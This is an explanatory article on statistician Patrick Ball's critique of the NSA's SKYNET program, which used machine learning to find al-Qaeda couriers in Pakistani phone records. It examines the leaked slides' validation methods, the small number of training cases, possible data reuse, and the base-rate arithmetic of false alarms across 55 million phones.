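# Patrick Ball's critique of the NSA's SKYNET courier-detection program

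## What the leaked NSA slides describe

In February 2016 the statistician Patrick Ball told the technology site Ars Technica that SKYNET was "bad science". The US National Security Agency (NSA) program used machine learning on Pakistani phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers. Ball's first complaint, quoted in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, was that the agency had very few known terrorists with which to train and test its model.

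Ball is director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which produces statistics on human rights abuses for courts and truth commissions. According to HRDAG, he took up the post in December 2015. He still held it when STATtrak interviewed him for *Using Statistics to Document Human Rights Violations* (2026). In September 2015 he was an expert witness for the prosecution in the trial of Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990. HRDAG (2015) reported from his testimony that political prisoners in Habré's jails died at 90 to 540 times the rate of adult men in the country.

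### The two slide decks

Ball critiqued an internal NSA presentation, *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, dated 5 June 2012. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, gave it to journalists as part of a large collection of NSA documents, and The Intercept published it on 8 May 2015.

In these slides, a courier is someone who carries messages for al-Qaeda's senior leadership (AQSL). The NSA analysts wanted to know whether, starting from "a handful of courier selectors", they could find others that "behave similarly". A selector is an identifier the NSA can search for, here a phone number or a SIM identity, and one person may have several. The analysts used metadata, meaning records of when, where and with whom a phone was used, without the content of calls. They scanned every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. They did not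 use call chaining, which works outward from a known suspect through the people he calls, so a phone could score highly even if its owner had never spoken to anyone under suspicion.

The Intercept published a companion deck on the same day, the NSA's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015). It covers the wider program, a collaboration across three NSA directorates with MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard as partners. The program used bulk call records from major Pakistani telecom providers. Here the analysts asked questions that a person could have written as rules, such as which phones had made a round trip between Peshawar and either Lahore or Faisalabad within the last month, and whom each traveler called on arrival. They also listed behavior they considered suspicious: swapping SIM cards or handsets too often, powering the phone down frequently, and using it little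 and only for incoming calls. "Courier machine learning models" is one entry in the same list, and a later slide includes a "human in the loop" to analyze and prioritize the travel reports.

The courier deck contains no full list of the classifier's inputs. Press accounts often treat the suspicious habits in the companion deck as those inputs, and some of them may have been. But the companion deck allows a phone's distance from known suspects to count, and the courier experiment left that measure out.

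People also often get the date wrong. ZME Science reported that the NSA had targeted terrorists with SKYNET "from as early as 2007", and the American Civil Liberties Union's catalog entry for the companion deck (ACLU, *SKYNET*, 2015) dates it to 8 January 2007. That is the date of a classification manual, which staff put on documents regardless of when they were written. The edition that replaced the manual identifies the earlier version by that date (NSA, 2013). The same date appears on an unrelated deck from October 2009 (NSA, *CNE Analysis in XKEYSCORE*, 2015) and on the released copy of an internal article from February 2005 in the Snowden archive (NSA, 2018). The companion deck contains travel data from November 2011, so it cannot have been written in 2007.

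### The courier experiment

The NSA analysts first turned each phone's records into 80 numbers, or features, covering the owner's daily routine, social contacts and travel. *SKYNET* (2015) shows only a few of these, including the average number of incoming voice calls a day and the number of different cell-tower areas in which a phone had appeared. By the second measure, the couriers traveled more than typical Pakistani phone users. When the analysts sorted a small sample of phones into a tree by similarity across all 80 features, the al-Qaeda groups "mostly" stayed together, with ordinary phones scattered among them.

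The NSA had seven pairs of identifiers for known couriers, each a phone number and a SIM card identity. Popular Science described these as seven known terrorists, but there may have been fewer than seven people, since one person may have several numbers.

To represent everyone else, the analysts drew selectors at random from the Pakistani population, 100,000 in the main experiment, and assumed that all belonged to innocent people. This is a fair shortcut if couriers are very rare, because a random sample will then contain almost none. The analysts gave no estimate of the base rate, which is the share of real couriers in the whole population.

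The NSA had too few couriers to set half of them aside for a test, so it used a leave-one-out test. It removed one of the seven pairs, trained the detector on the other six, and scored the removed pair to see how well it stood out from the random selectors. It repeated this for each pair. The removed pair serves as held-out data, meaning records kept out of training so that the model can be tested on a case it has not seen.

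A detector of this kind gives each phone a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a phone is flagged. A stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate, the share of non-couriers wrongly flagged, but raises the miss rate, the share of real couriers the classifier fails to flag. To compare detectors, the analysts fixed the miss rate at 50% and reported the resulting false alarm rates. According to one slide, very low false alarm rates are possible "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

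The NSA analysts' first detector was a centroid, which averages the features of the known couriers into a single profile and scores every other phone by its closeness to that profile. Early trials looked passable, with an equal error rate (the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally frequent) of between 10% and 20%. The analysts then tested it on a more realistic set of phones, which had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. Performance was "much worse". At a 50% miss rate, the centroid wrongly flagged 20% of randomly selected phones when it used all the features and 43% when it used only outgoing activity, compared with 50% for random guessing.

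The analysts got far better results from a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one score. Each tree is built on a random part of the data and sorts phones through a series of tests, such as whether a phone has appeared in more than a certain number of places. The forest learns from examples of both couriers and non-couriers, so it can pick out the combinations of features that separate them, whereas the centroid represents only the average courier. The 100,000 random selectors served as the non-couriers in training, and the analysts also gave 100,000 as the number of selectors in the test. The forest's false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate was 0.18%, or about 180 of the 100,000.

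The analysts then looked for more couriers to train on by searching Anchory for reports containing both "courier" and "S2I11", which looks like the code of an NSA office. MuckRock's *ANCHORY, the NSA's intelligence catalog database of the '90s* describes Anchory as a searchable catalog of Reuters news and reports from the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The analysts scraped the selectors from the matching reports and kept only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns in SmartTracker, an NSA tool for analyzing phones' movements. Retraining the forest with these additions lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008%, about 8 in 100,000.

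That is a large gain from weak labels. A phone number can appear in a report about couriers without belonging to a courier, and the analysts did not record how many selectors they had added or any check on who owned them. Because of the travel filter, they also chose the new examples partly for the kind of behavior the classifier was supposed to discover.

The table below gives the full results from the NSA's *SKYNET* slides. The false alarm rates and reciprocal ranks come from the test with 100,000 selectors, and the last two columns come from the run on all 55 million. A dash means the analysts did not report that figure.

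| Classifier | Couriers it learned from | Features used | False alarm rate (miss rate 50%) | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 500: already tasked | Top 100: already tasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | None | 50% | 1/23,000 (simulated) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid | Known couriers | All | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Centroid | Known couriers | Outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | – | – |
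| Random forest | Known couriers | Outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and Anchory selectors | Outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

Mean reciprocal rank measures how near the top of the list the real couriers land. Each held-out courier is ranked by score among the test selectors. First place is worth 1, second place 1/2, and tenth place 1/10, and the measure is the average of these fractions, so higher is better. On this measure, the centroid with outgoing features did slightly worse than guessing. The forest did far better, at 1/9.9, but adding the Anchory selectors lowered its result to 1/14 while cutting the false alarm rate more than twentyfold.

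One number can improve while the other gets worse because the average of reciprocals depends mostly on the couriers who rank highest, whereas the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the courier in the middle of the group. If the average runs over the seven pairs, a value of 1/9.9 means that the seven reciprocals add up to about 0.71, so no held-out courier can have ranked first. One in second place and another in fifth would account for nearly all of the total. The extra training data apparently moved the middling couriers up the list and the leaders down a little. With only seven cases, a change in the rank of one or two can change either figure substantially.

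### The run on 55 million phones

After the test, the analysts ran the classifiers on all 55 million selectors. They had no list of true couriers to check the results against, so they could not calculate precision, the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers. Instead, they looked at how many of the highest-scoring selectors were already tasked, meaning that the NSA had marked them for collection. Tasking shows earlier suspicion but does not prove guilt. The analysts reasoned that if many of the highest scorers were already tasked, the classifier was probably finding the right sort of person.

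With the Anchory selectors in its training data, the forest put 21 tasked selectors in its top 500 and 6 in its top 100, compared with 0.64 and 0.13 expected by chance. The NSA team described the top-100 result as a 46-fold improvement over random. For the forest trained only on the known couriers, the improvement was sevenfold. The chance rate of 0.64 in 500 implies that about 70,000 of the 55 million selectors were already tasked.

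An improvement of 46 times over chance is hard to attribute to luck, but it is weaker evidence that the program found couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list of top hits included people with supposed links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". Each would count as a success whether or not he had ever carried a message. The analysts also did not report whether they had excluded the selectors used in training from the count, and the NSA might be expected to have tasked those phones because they came from intelligence reports on couriers. Of the top 500 selectors, 479 were not tasked. On one slide the analysts presented "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as discoveries, but they showed no independent confirmation, and even a tiny false alarm rate would produce many false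 alarms among 55 million phones.

The only person named in the slides as a top result was a journalist. One slide identified the highest-scoring selector that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", where "PROB" seems to mean "probably". Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian national, was Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden in person several times. The slide included his photograph, his employer and a number from a US terrorism watch list, and labeled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood.

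Zaidan, who later sued the US government, told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organization. In a written statement, he called it "an absurd distortion of the truth" to infer a journalist's affiliations from his contact book, phone logs or sources. Peter Bergen, a writer on al-Qaeda who had known him for more than a decade, described him as a first-class journalist with access that no Western reporter had. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain the basis for the label.

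The label probably did not come from the classifier. As The Intercept pointed out, a watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on Zaidan before SKYNET scored his phone. The classifier found that he moved and made calls like a courier, which may well have been accurate for a reporter who traveled to meet al-Qaeda's leaders. The analysts were looking for "different people using phones in similar ways", and a journalist who covers al-Qaeda fits that description without being a courier.

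The analysts used Zaidan's case to illustrate what the program could do, but they were cautious about the project as a whole. They headed the last slide "Preliminary results" and wrote that they were "on the right track" with much still to do. The results they listed included a 0.008% false alarm rate and a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, but the latter came from the earlier forest, which had a higher false alarm rate. They wrote that the number of tasked selectors near the top of the list was "hopefully indicative of the detector performing well 'in the wild'".

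## Ball's case that the method was unsound

Most readers saw Ball's objections in outlets that quoted his remarks to Ars Technica, including ZME Science and Mic, in *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*. Ball complained about the shortage of known terrorists, then said that if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training, its "assessment of the fit is completely bullshit". Analysts usually keep some records out of training to use for testing, and he said that without this step the reported accuracy would be "ridiculously optimistic". He also expected the model to "totally overlook" terrorists who differed statistically from the ones it had learned from.

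Ball's "bad science" remark was about how the scores might be used. He said that classification is "inherently probabilistic", but that condemning someone to death should require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". A "probable terrorist" score near the threshold falls far short of that standard. He also doubted that the classifier worked, because there "simply aren't enough positive cases" for a random forest to learn from.

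Ball was more measured when he told SC Magazine over Twitter that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. This version of his case is stronger because it does not depend on whether the NSA reused its data.

The limited evidence in the slides supports Ball's point about reasonable doubt. A random forest's score is usually the share of its trees that classify a phone as a courier's, not the probability that the phone belongs to a courier. The analysts trained the trees on a handful of couriers and 100,000 other phones, a mix they chose themselves, so a score of 0.9 would not mean a 90% chance of guilt. A phone just above the threshold also differs very little from one just below it. But the analysts examined only the 500 highest-scoring phones, a much stricter cutoff than the threshold in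 their test, and they did not propose in the slides to strike anyone. Ball's objection applies to using the scores to decide whom to strike, which would have to come later.

### Did the NSA test on its training data?

Ball's harshest remark applied only if the NSA had tested its model on the same records it used for training. That was not true of the couriers, because the NSA used a leave-one-out test. Popular Science described this test right after quoting the remark and attributed the description to Ball. If the attribution is right, he knew the couriers were held out and may have been referring to the innocent phones.

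The analysts did not say whether the 100,000 random selectors used in training were the same phones as the 100,000 used in the test.

Any overlap between the training and test data would make the false alarm rate look too low, because a random forest fits its training data closely. In the standard method, each tree learns from a random sample that includes about 63% of the records, and it keeps splitting them until every final group contains only couriers or only non-couriers. The tree therefore classifies every innocent person's phone in its sample correctly, however oddly the owner behaves.

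Suppose a bus driver's phone looks so much like a courier's that 60% of trees would flag it if trained without it. If the phone was in the training data as a non-courier, only the 37% of trees whose random training samples omitted it could still flag it, and its score would fall to about 22%. With a threshold of 40%, the test would count the driver as correctly rejected, when a test on phones left out of training would have counted a false alarm. The held-out couriers' scores would not fall in this way, so the analysts would be comparing fair scores for couriers with artificially low scores for everyone else. The false alarm rate would then be higher on the full 55 million phones, nearly all of them new to the forest, than in the test.

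The analysts could easily have avoided this by drawing a second sample from the 55 million selectors, or by scoring each training phone using only the trees trained without it. They may well have done so. Ball's charge is unproven on this point, but nothing in the slides refutes it.

Reuse could also have occurred among the couriers when the analysts added selectors from intelligence reports, the step that lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008%. One would expect reports about couriers to include the known couriers. If a report listed a second number for one of them, the forest could have trained on the same man it was supposed to find. The analysts did not mention checking for this.

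Many retellings omitted the "if" from Ball's criticism. SiliconANGLE (2016), citing Ball, reported that the NSA had not tested SKYNET with any new data. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* was more careful. It said the program "does not appear" to have had such a test, then quoted Ball's conditional sentence. TechRaptor described the held-out test correctly but reported that Ball had called SKYNET itself "completely bullshit". Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* said that an unspecified training flaw "makes the results unsound".

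The writer Cory Doctorow went furthest, in Pluralistic's *Machine learning sucks at covid* (2021). He wrote that the NSA statisticians' "gravest statistical sin" was recycling their training data to validate their model. As he explained, this would test whether a model can recall what it has already seen, not whether it can generalize. But he described known terrorists being fed back into the model, and the NSA had held its known couriers out. The leaked file he linked to is "Problem Book", not the SKYNET deck.

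### How much seven couriers can show

Ball's complaint about the number of cases holds up much better. The NSA reported its false alarm rates at a miss rate of 50%, but the test had only seven couriers, so the forest must have found three or four of them. If it found four, the hit rate in the test was 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 90%. If it found three, the interval is 10% to 82%. Either a detector that misses four couriers in five or one that misses only one in five could have produced the NSA's result. The agency would have needed nearly 100 couriers to estimate the hit rate to within ten percentage points either way.

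The false alarm rate is also uncertain, even though the analysts measured it on 100,000 phones. The lowest rate, 0.008%, amounts to only eight phones, and random sampling alone gives a 95% range of about three to 16. The threshold adds more uncertainty, because it depended on the middle courier's score. If that courier's phone had looked slightly more ordinary during the weeks of collection, the threshold would have been lower and there could have been several times as many false alarms.

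Seven cases are still enough to show that the forest had learned something. If it had ranked phones at random, the chance of four or more of the seven couriers landing in the top 0.18% would have been less than one in a billion. Unless the test was contaminated, Ball went too far in doubting that the classifier worked at all. It could distinguish most, or at least nearly half, of these couriers' phones from almost all randomly chosen Pakistani phones. It is much harder to know whether it could do the same for other couriers.

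The held-out test also gives some protection against coincidence. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, argue that mass surveillance is unlikely to pinpoint terrorists, partly because of spurious correlations and the "curse of dimensionality", the difficulty of learning from few examples with many features. The NSA used 80 features and trained on six couriers at a time. On a feature unrelated to being a courier, all six will fall in the same half of the population about one time in 32. If the 80 features were independent and unrelated to being a courier, two or three would appear to describe couriers by chance. But a forest that relied on these coincidences would do no better than chance on the held-out seventh courier.

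This protection weakens when analysts use the same test to choose between models. The NSA team plotted results for six detectors, four versions of the centroid and two of the forest, all scored on the same seven pairs. The best score in such a comparison partly reflects luck. *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* describes a published case in which Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) claimed that a random forest predicted the outbreak of civil wars better than older statistical models. They had used one round of cross-validation, a family of methods that includes the leave-one-out test, both to tune the model and to estimate its error. When the critics separated tuning from error estimation, the claimed advantage did not hold up. Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the NSA's drop from 20% false alarms to 0.18%, but it could easily have determined which of the two forests looked better.

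### Were the seven cases independent?

All of these calculations treat the seven pairs as seven separate cases. The slides give some reason to doubt that they are, though Ball did not raise this point in the remarks these outlets quoted.

The seven pairs may belong to fewer than seven people, since a courier who swaps SIM cards to avoid detection could appear twice. If two pairs belonged to one man, holding out the first would leave the second in the training data, with the same home, routes and daily routine. Finding the held-out phone would then show only that the forest could recognize a man whose data it had been trained on. Two couriers who worked for the same leader and drove the same roads would cause a milder version of the problem.

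Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, illustrates the general problem with a model that predicts students' marks from data on several schools. Leaving out one student at a time shows how well the model will do for new students at those schools, but testing how it will do at a new school requires leaving out a whole school. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, makes the same point mathematically, showing that cross-validation can be too optimistic when cases depend on each other in ways the modeler has ignored.

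The NSA tested its method by leaving out one known courier at a time, but the seven couriers may have come from only two groups. In the diagram that sorts phones by similarity, four selectors appear to be labeled "AQSL Remote Comms" and three "AQSL Local Comms", which would account for all seven. The four remote selectors are side by side, while one of the local ones is among ordinary phones. A random forest that had learned to recognize only the remote group would find four couriers and miss three, close to the 50% miss rate that the analysts reported. This is speculation, since the analysts did not record which couriers the forest found. But if it is right, the forest had learned to find more members of one group, and its success rate with other kinds of couriers could be close to zero.

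### Choosing couriers by how they travel

Ball called the training data unrepresentative as well as insufficient. The seven couriers were those American intelligence had already identified, so they were not a random sample, as TechRaptor noted. Couriers who avoid detection may well use their phones differently. Testing on a held-out courier cannot reveal such a difference, because that courier comes from the same group as the other six. In fairness, the analysts were looking for phones that "behave similarly" to those of known couriers, a narrower aim than finding terrorists in general. But their 50% miss rate then applies only to couriers who resemble the known ones.

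Ball returned to this problem in a 2018 talk about predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur. *Machine Learning, Biased Models, and Finding the Truth* (Shein, 2018) reports that Ball and his colleagues rebuilt a popular predictive policing algorithm and applied it to drug crime in Oakland, California. A public health survey had put the heaviest drug use near the University of California, but the algorithm sent police back to the places where they had already made arrests, because it had learned where police look for drugs.

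The NSA's attempt to get more training data probably made its sample less representative. The analysts filtered the extra selectors by travel, which was also one of the classifier's features. This makes the procedure circular, though that criticism comes from comparing the slides, not from Ball's quoted remarks. If half of all couriers crossed the country and the other half carried messages around a single city, the filter would remove most of the second half, and the classifier would learn to identify couriers by their travel.

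The analysts did not say which selectors they tested on, so it is unclear how far this affected the 0.008% figure. If they tested only on the original seven pairs, the new examples may have made the forest better at finding those seven, who did travel more than most people. If they also held out and scored some of the new selectors, the test partly measured whether the forest could rediscover the analysts' own filter. Keevers makes the related point that when labels are uncertain, accuracy on a test set shows that a model is consistent with its labels, which may be wrong.

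The analysts' evaluation of the results was circular in the same way. On their final slide, they listed the discovery of selectors with "courier-like" travel patterns as a finding. A random forest trained on phones chosen for their travel patterns would be expected to return more phones of that kind, whoever owned them.

### Ball's own random forest

Ball soon used the same algorithm for a different purpose. In March 2017, HRDAG's *Locating Hidden Graves in Mexico* presented a model that predicts which municipalities contain clandestine graves, so that families of the disappeared know where to press for a search. HRDAG built the model with two Mexican partners, the nonprofit Data Cívica and the human rights program at the Universidad Iberoamericana, and reported that it had no false positives or false negatives on data from 2013 and 2014.

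Meltis, Ruiz and Ball (2017) describe an expanded version, a random forest, in *New results for the identification of municipalities with clandestine graves in Mexico*. They labeled a municipality as positive if the press had reported a grave there. As negatives, they chose 100 municipalities where they believed, from context, that a grave was very unlikely. For each year, they randomly split the labeled cases in half 1,000 times, each time training the forest on one half and testing it on the other. For 2015, they counted 355 correct predictions in the 1,000 runs and no false positives. Ball said in his 2018 talk that the model was perfect more than a third of the time.

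Repeating the split adds no evidence, since it reuses the same municipalities, but it shows how much the result depends on which cases are in the test. The NSA could not have done much of this, because there are only 35 ways to divide seven pairs into a group of four and a group of three.

Ball's team could also check its model against outside data. Official records obtained later confirmed graves in several municipalities that the model had ranked highly using only press reports, including San Fernando in Tamaulipas and Nogales in Sonora. The NSA's nearest equivalent was its count of tasked selectors, which reflects only the agency's earlier suspicions.

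In one respect, though, Ball's team set itself an easier test than the NSA did. It picked negatives that seemed very unlikely to contain graves, and avoiding false positives among such clear cases is fairly easy. The NSA drew its innocent phones at random. HRDAG also interprets failed predictions generously. According to its *Mexico* project page, finding graves where the model gives a high probability confirms that the model works, while finding none suggests that a more intensive search might succeed. The NSA analysts reasoned similarly when they presented high scorers who were not under surveillance as discoveries.

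HRDAG's page lists no publications on the model after November 2017. HRDAG's two partners have since worked with other groups on a different method that can narrow the search within a state, as Amnesty International's *On the Path to Proving Our Model* (2023) describes. In Baja California, they mapped 160 known graves and found that 144 were in the 17.2% of the state that is easy to reach by car but hard to see into. In April 2023, families and more than 100 volunteers searched in the state for 15 days and found two clandestine graves using the mapped areas. Amnesty International does not report how many mapped areas they searched without success, so the finds do not show how often the method is right.

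Every classifier makes mistakes, and Ball thinks its builders should decide which ones they prefer. "What kind of error do we want the machine to make?" he asked, as quoted in *The ghost in the machine* (Grossman, 2017). A false positive in the Mexican project wastes searchers' time, while a false negative may leave a family without an answer, so it makes sense to accept more false positives. The NSA analysts made the opposite choice and accepted missing half the couriers to keep false alarms rare. That is reasonable if wrongly suspecting someone is the worse mistake. But in his 2018 talk Ball also asked who is harmed by an error, and with SKYNET it is the phone's owner, who cannot know about the score or challenge it.

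## How many innocent people would be flagged

Another of Ball's objections holds even if the NSA tested its model properly. He told Ars Technica that real terrorists make up a tiny share of the population, so even a small false positive rate leads to "misidentification of lots of people as terrorists", as ZME Science quoted him.

At the NSA's best false alarm rate, 0.008%, the random forest flags eight out of every 100,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a courier also depends on how rare couriers are. If a group of 100,000 people includes one courier and the forest flags him, it flags nine people in total, and eight of them are innocent. Concluding from the low false alarm rate alone that a flagged person is almost certainly a courier is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

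### The arithmetic for 55 million phones

Precision, the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers, depends on the base rate (b), the miss rate (m) and the false alarm rate (f). The classifier correctly flags a fraction b × (1 − m) of all phones and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − b) × f, so:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The NSA analysts reported the miss rate and the false-alarm rate but not the base rate, which is the share of phones that belong to couriers. Nearly all of the 55 million phones belong to people who are not couriers, so the number of false alarms is close to 55 million times the false-alarm rate. That gives 99,000 false alarms at a rate of 0.18% and 4,400 at 0.008%.

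The number of couriers is a guess. The table below assumes either 100 or 1,000, with one phone each, and assumes that the forest finds half of them, as in the NSA's test.

| False alarm rate | Couriers (assumed) | Couriers found | False alarms | Precision | Flagged phones per courier found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% | 1,981 |
| 0.18% | 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% | 199 |
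| 0.008% | 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% | 89 |
| 0.008% | 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% | 10 |

Even in the most favorable row, nine out of ten flagged phones belong to people who are not couriers. Half of the flagged phones would belong to couriers only if Pakistan had 8,800 couriers at the lower false alarm rate, or 198,000 at the higher rate.

A better classifier could also raise the precision, but with 100 couriers, half of its flags would be correct only if it flagged about one innocent person's phone in a million. The NSA could not have confirmed such a rate with 100,000 test phones. Even if the analysts had seen no false alarms, the true rate could have been as high as three in 100,000, or 1,650 of the 55 million phones.

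The 4,400 figure is rough too, since sampling error in the NSA's test alone gives a range of about 1,900 to 8,700. These figures are counts of selectors, so the number of people could be somewhat smaller.

Thousands of ordinary people can resemble a courier by coincidence, even on a profile with dozens of features. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the example of a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about one in 30 decillion (3 followed by 34 zeros). But the system counts matches on any 15, and the average innocent person matches five by chance. It would therefore flag 0.0226% of innocent people, or about 226 in a city of a million.

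SKYNET's random forest did not count matches in this way, so Pollanen's numbers do not apply to it. His general point is still relevant, since a person can look like a courier in many different ways. Some people, such as truck drivers, traders and reporters, resemble couriers because they also travel for work.

### Where the 99,000 and 15,000 figures come from

Popular Science and Nextgov both correctly matched the 99,000 false alarms to the 0.18% rate. SiliconANGLE's *SKYNET, an AI system built by the NSA to locate terrorists* (2016) matched them to the 0.008% rate, but 99,000 is more than 22 times too high for that rate.

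The figure of about 15,000 comes from applying 0.008% to everyone in Pakistan. Christian Grothoff, who co-wrote the Ars Technica report, made this calculation in a later talk, *Big Data, Little Data, No Such Data* (Grothoff, 2017). He put the population at 192 million and the number of "innocent citizens" at 15,280, or 343,800 at the higher rate. (Both results correspond to 191 million people.) But the NSA scanned 55 million selectors, not the whole population, which includes young children. Grothoff's totals are therefore about three and a half times too high for the run the NSA described.

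George Danezis, a security professor at University College London, was more cautious. He told Ars Technica, according to Mic, that a 0.18% false-positive rate would still misclassify thousands of innocent people. That is an understatement, since 0.18% of 55 million phones is about 99,000.

All these numbers count phones above the threshold the analysts used to compare detectors. The analysts did not say they had ever made a list of everyone above it.

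### What a false alarm costs

The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Ars Technica that when Google makes a mistake, people see an advertisement for a car they do not want, but "if the government makes a mistake, they kill innocents". An advertiser can profit from a list that is 1% accurate because the other 99% of people on it lose almost nothing. Schneier assumes that a false alarm could lead to a death, which depends on how the government used the scores.

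In *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (The Reasoner, 2016), the logician Hykel Hosni wrote that SKYNET's mistakes came down to "nothing more sophisticated than the base-rate fallacy", which textbooks illustrate with HIV tests on randomly chosen people. He added that many readers doubted the NSA could have missed such a well-known error, and that the slides might show only part of the story.

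Those readers were probably right. The NSA analysts never wrote that a flagged phone was likely to be a courier's. In the full run they looked only at the top of the list, which is what we would expect if they knew that most phones above the threshold would be false alarms. It would be a fallacy to treat the flagged people as probable couriers, but not simply to have many false alarms.

Some critics think the base rate makes such programs worthless. Ten years before the SKYNET controversy, Schneier endorsed a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*. Rudmin assumed that there were 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans, and that the NSA could identify 40% of the terrorists while wrongly flagging 0.01% of everyone else. Only 1.3% of the people flagged would be terrorists. With a 90% hit rate and a 0.001%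 false alarm rate, the figure rose to 23%, which he still considered useless because it was worse than flipping a coin. Schneier used the base-rate argument again in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* to criticize a US airport screening program.

The comparison with a coin is wrong, as several of Schneier's readers pointed out. Terrorists would be as rare in a group chosen by coin flip as in the whole country, one in 300,000. In a list with 23% precision, the proportion of terrorists is about 69,000 times higher. Another reader noted that you can't judge whether a program is worthwhile from its precision alone, because you also have to weigh the harm of suspecting an innocent person against the harm of missing a terrorist.

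People may accept many false alarms if they think the consequences are mild. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about the automated screening of travelers. On average, respondents would tolerate a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel. The same rate in Pakistan would flag about eight million phones. But Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, and the survey was about further checks on passengers, not drone strikes.

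### Leads from a ranked list

In 2006, the computer scientist Ed Felten defended this kind of screening in Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*. He imagined a million intercepted messages, ten of them criminal, and a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Only about 1% of the flagged messages would be criminal. Felten still thought that listening to ten innocent conversations could be justified if the eleventh allowed the police to stop a serious crime. He added that an agency could measure its error rate as it went along and adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, though it would then miss more criminals.

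Martin Robbins made a similar case for SKYNET in the Guardian. According to the summary in *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016), he argued that sifting a large dataset for candidates is normal practice, and that the candidates were leads for tracking an organization's activity and were unlikely to be targets themselves.

The arithmetic considerably strengthens this reply. With 100 couriers among 55 million phones, an analyst who checked phones at random would check about 550,000 for every courier found. Using the better forest's list, the analyst would check 89. If each phone took a day to check, 20 analysts could finish that list in about a year. The earlier forest's list, with its 99,000 false alarms, would take the same team more than two decades.

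Analysts also don't have to read the whole list. Medical researchers judge some detectors by their top-ranked results. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes software that looks for rare cancer cells in images containing around 100,000 cells. That is far too many for a person to check, so the researchers count how many cancer cells are among the 400 the software ranks as most suspicious. The NSA analysts likewise looked at the top 500 of 55 million phones, or 0.0009%. At most 500 phones on such a list could belong to innocent people, rather than 4,400 or 99,000.

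A shorter list misses more couriers, and the NSA's test results suggest that this one would miss most of them. The better forest's mean reciprocal rank was 1/14. If that is an average over the seven known pairs, the reciprocals of their ranks add up to 0.5. For the false alarm rate to be 0.008%, three or four of the couriers must have ranked ninth or better, contributing at least 1/9 each. The leading courier can then have ranked no higher than fourth, behind three of the 100,000 random phones. Among 55 million phones, about 1,650 would be ahead of him.

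This crude extrapolation from three phones suggests that none of the seven would have made the top 500 if the forest had not already trained on him. An analyst who read only the top of the list would have a manageable job but might find hardly any new couriers.

### What the top 500 can show

The 21 tasked selectors in the top 500 partly support the case for ranked leads, because they show that the random forest was concentrating people who interested the agency near the top of its ranking.

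The number of tasked selectors in the list does not reveal its precision, since very different lists could give the same count. Suppose 250 of the 500 phones belonged to couriers, and the NSA had already tasked one courier in 12. The list would then contain about 21 tasked selectors. The count would be about the same if the list contained no couriers, only people who traveled often through areas of interest to the NSA, and the agency was already watching 4% of them.

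The number of couriers in the country limits how many of the top 500 phones could have belonged to couriers. If there were only 100 couriers, with one phone each, at least 400 of the 500 phones belonged to other people, even if the forest had found every courier. If there were 1,000, all 500 could in principle have been couriers' phones.

The other 479 selectors could be errors or discoveries. A useful program has to find people the agency does not already know about, so most of its value would lie in these untasked selectors. A false alarm among them also does the most new harm, because it brings suspicion on someone nobody had suspected. *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* warns that pursuing false positives diverts scarce resources from real threats and leads to unfair harassment and even prosecution.

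Human review is the usual remedy for false positives. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* calculates that an algorithm with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge 10,000 people in a population of 10 million, and concludes that people would have to check its results. European law already requires officials to verify every automated match from air passenger screening before passing it on. Wernick and colleagues report that the EU's screening would produce about 500,000 false positives a year at 99.9% accuracy. They argue that European judges relied on this review without considering how many false positives the base rate would create, and note that mistakes can still get through.

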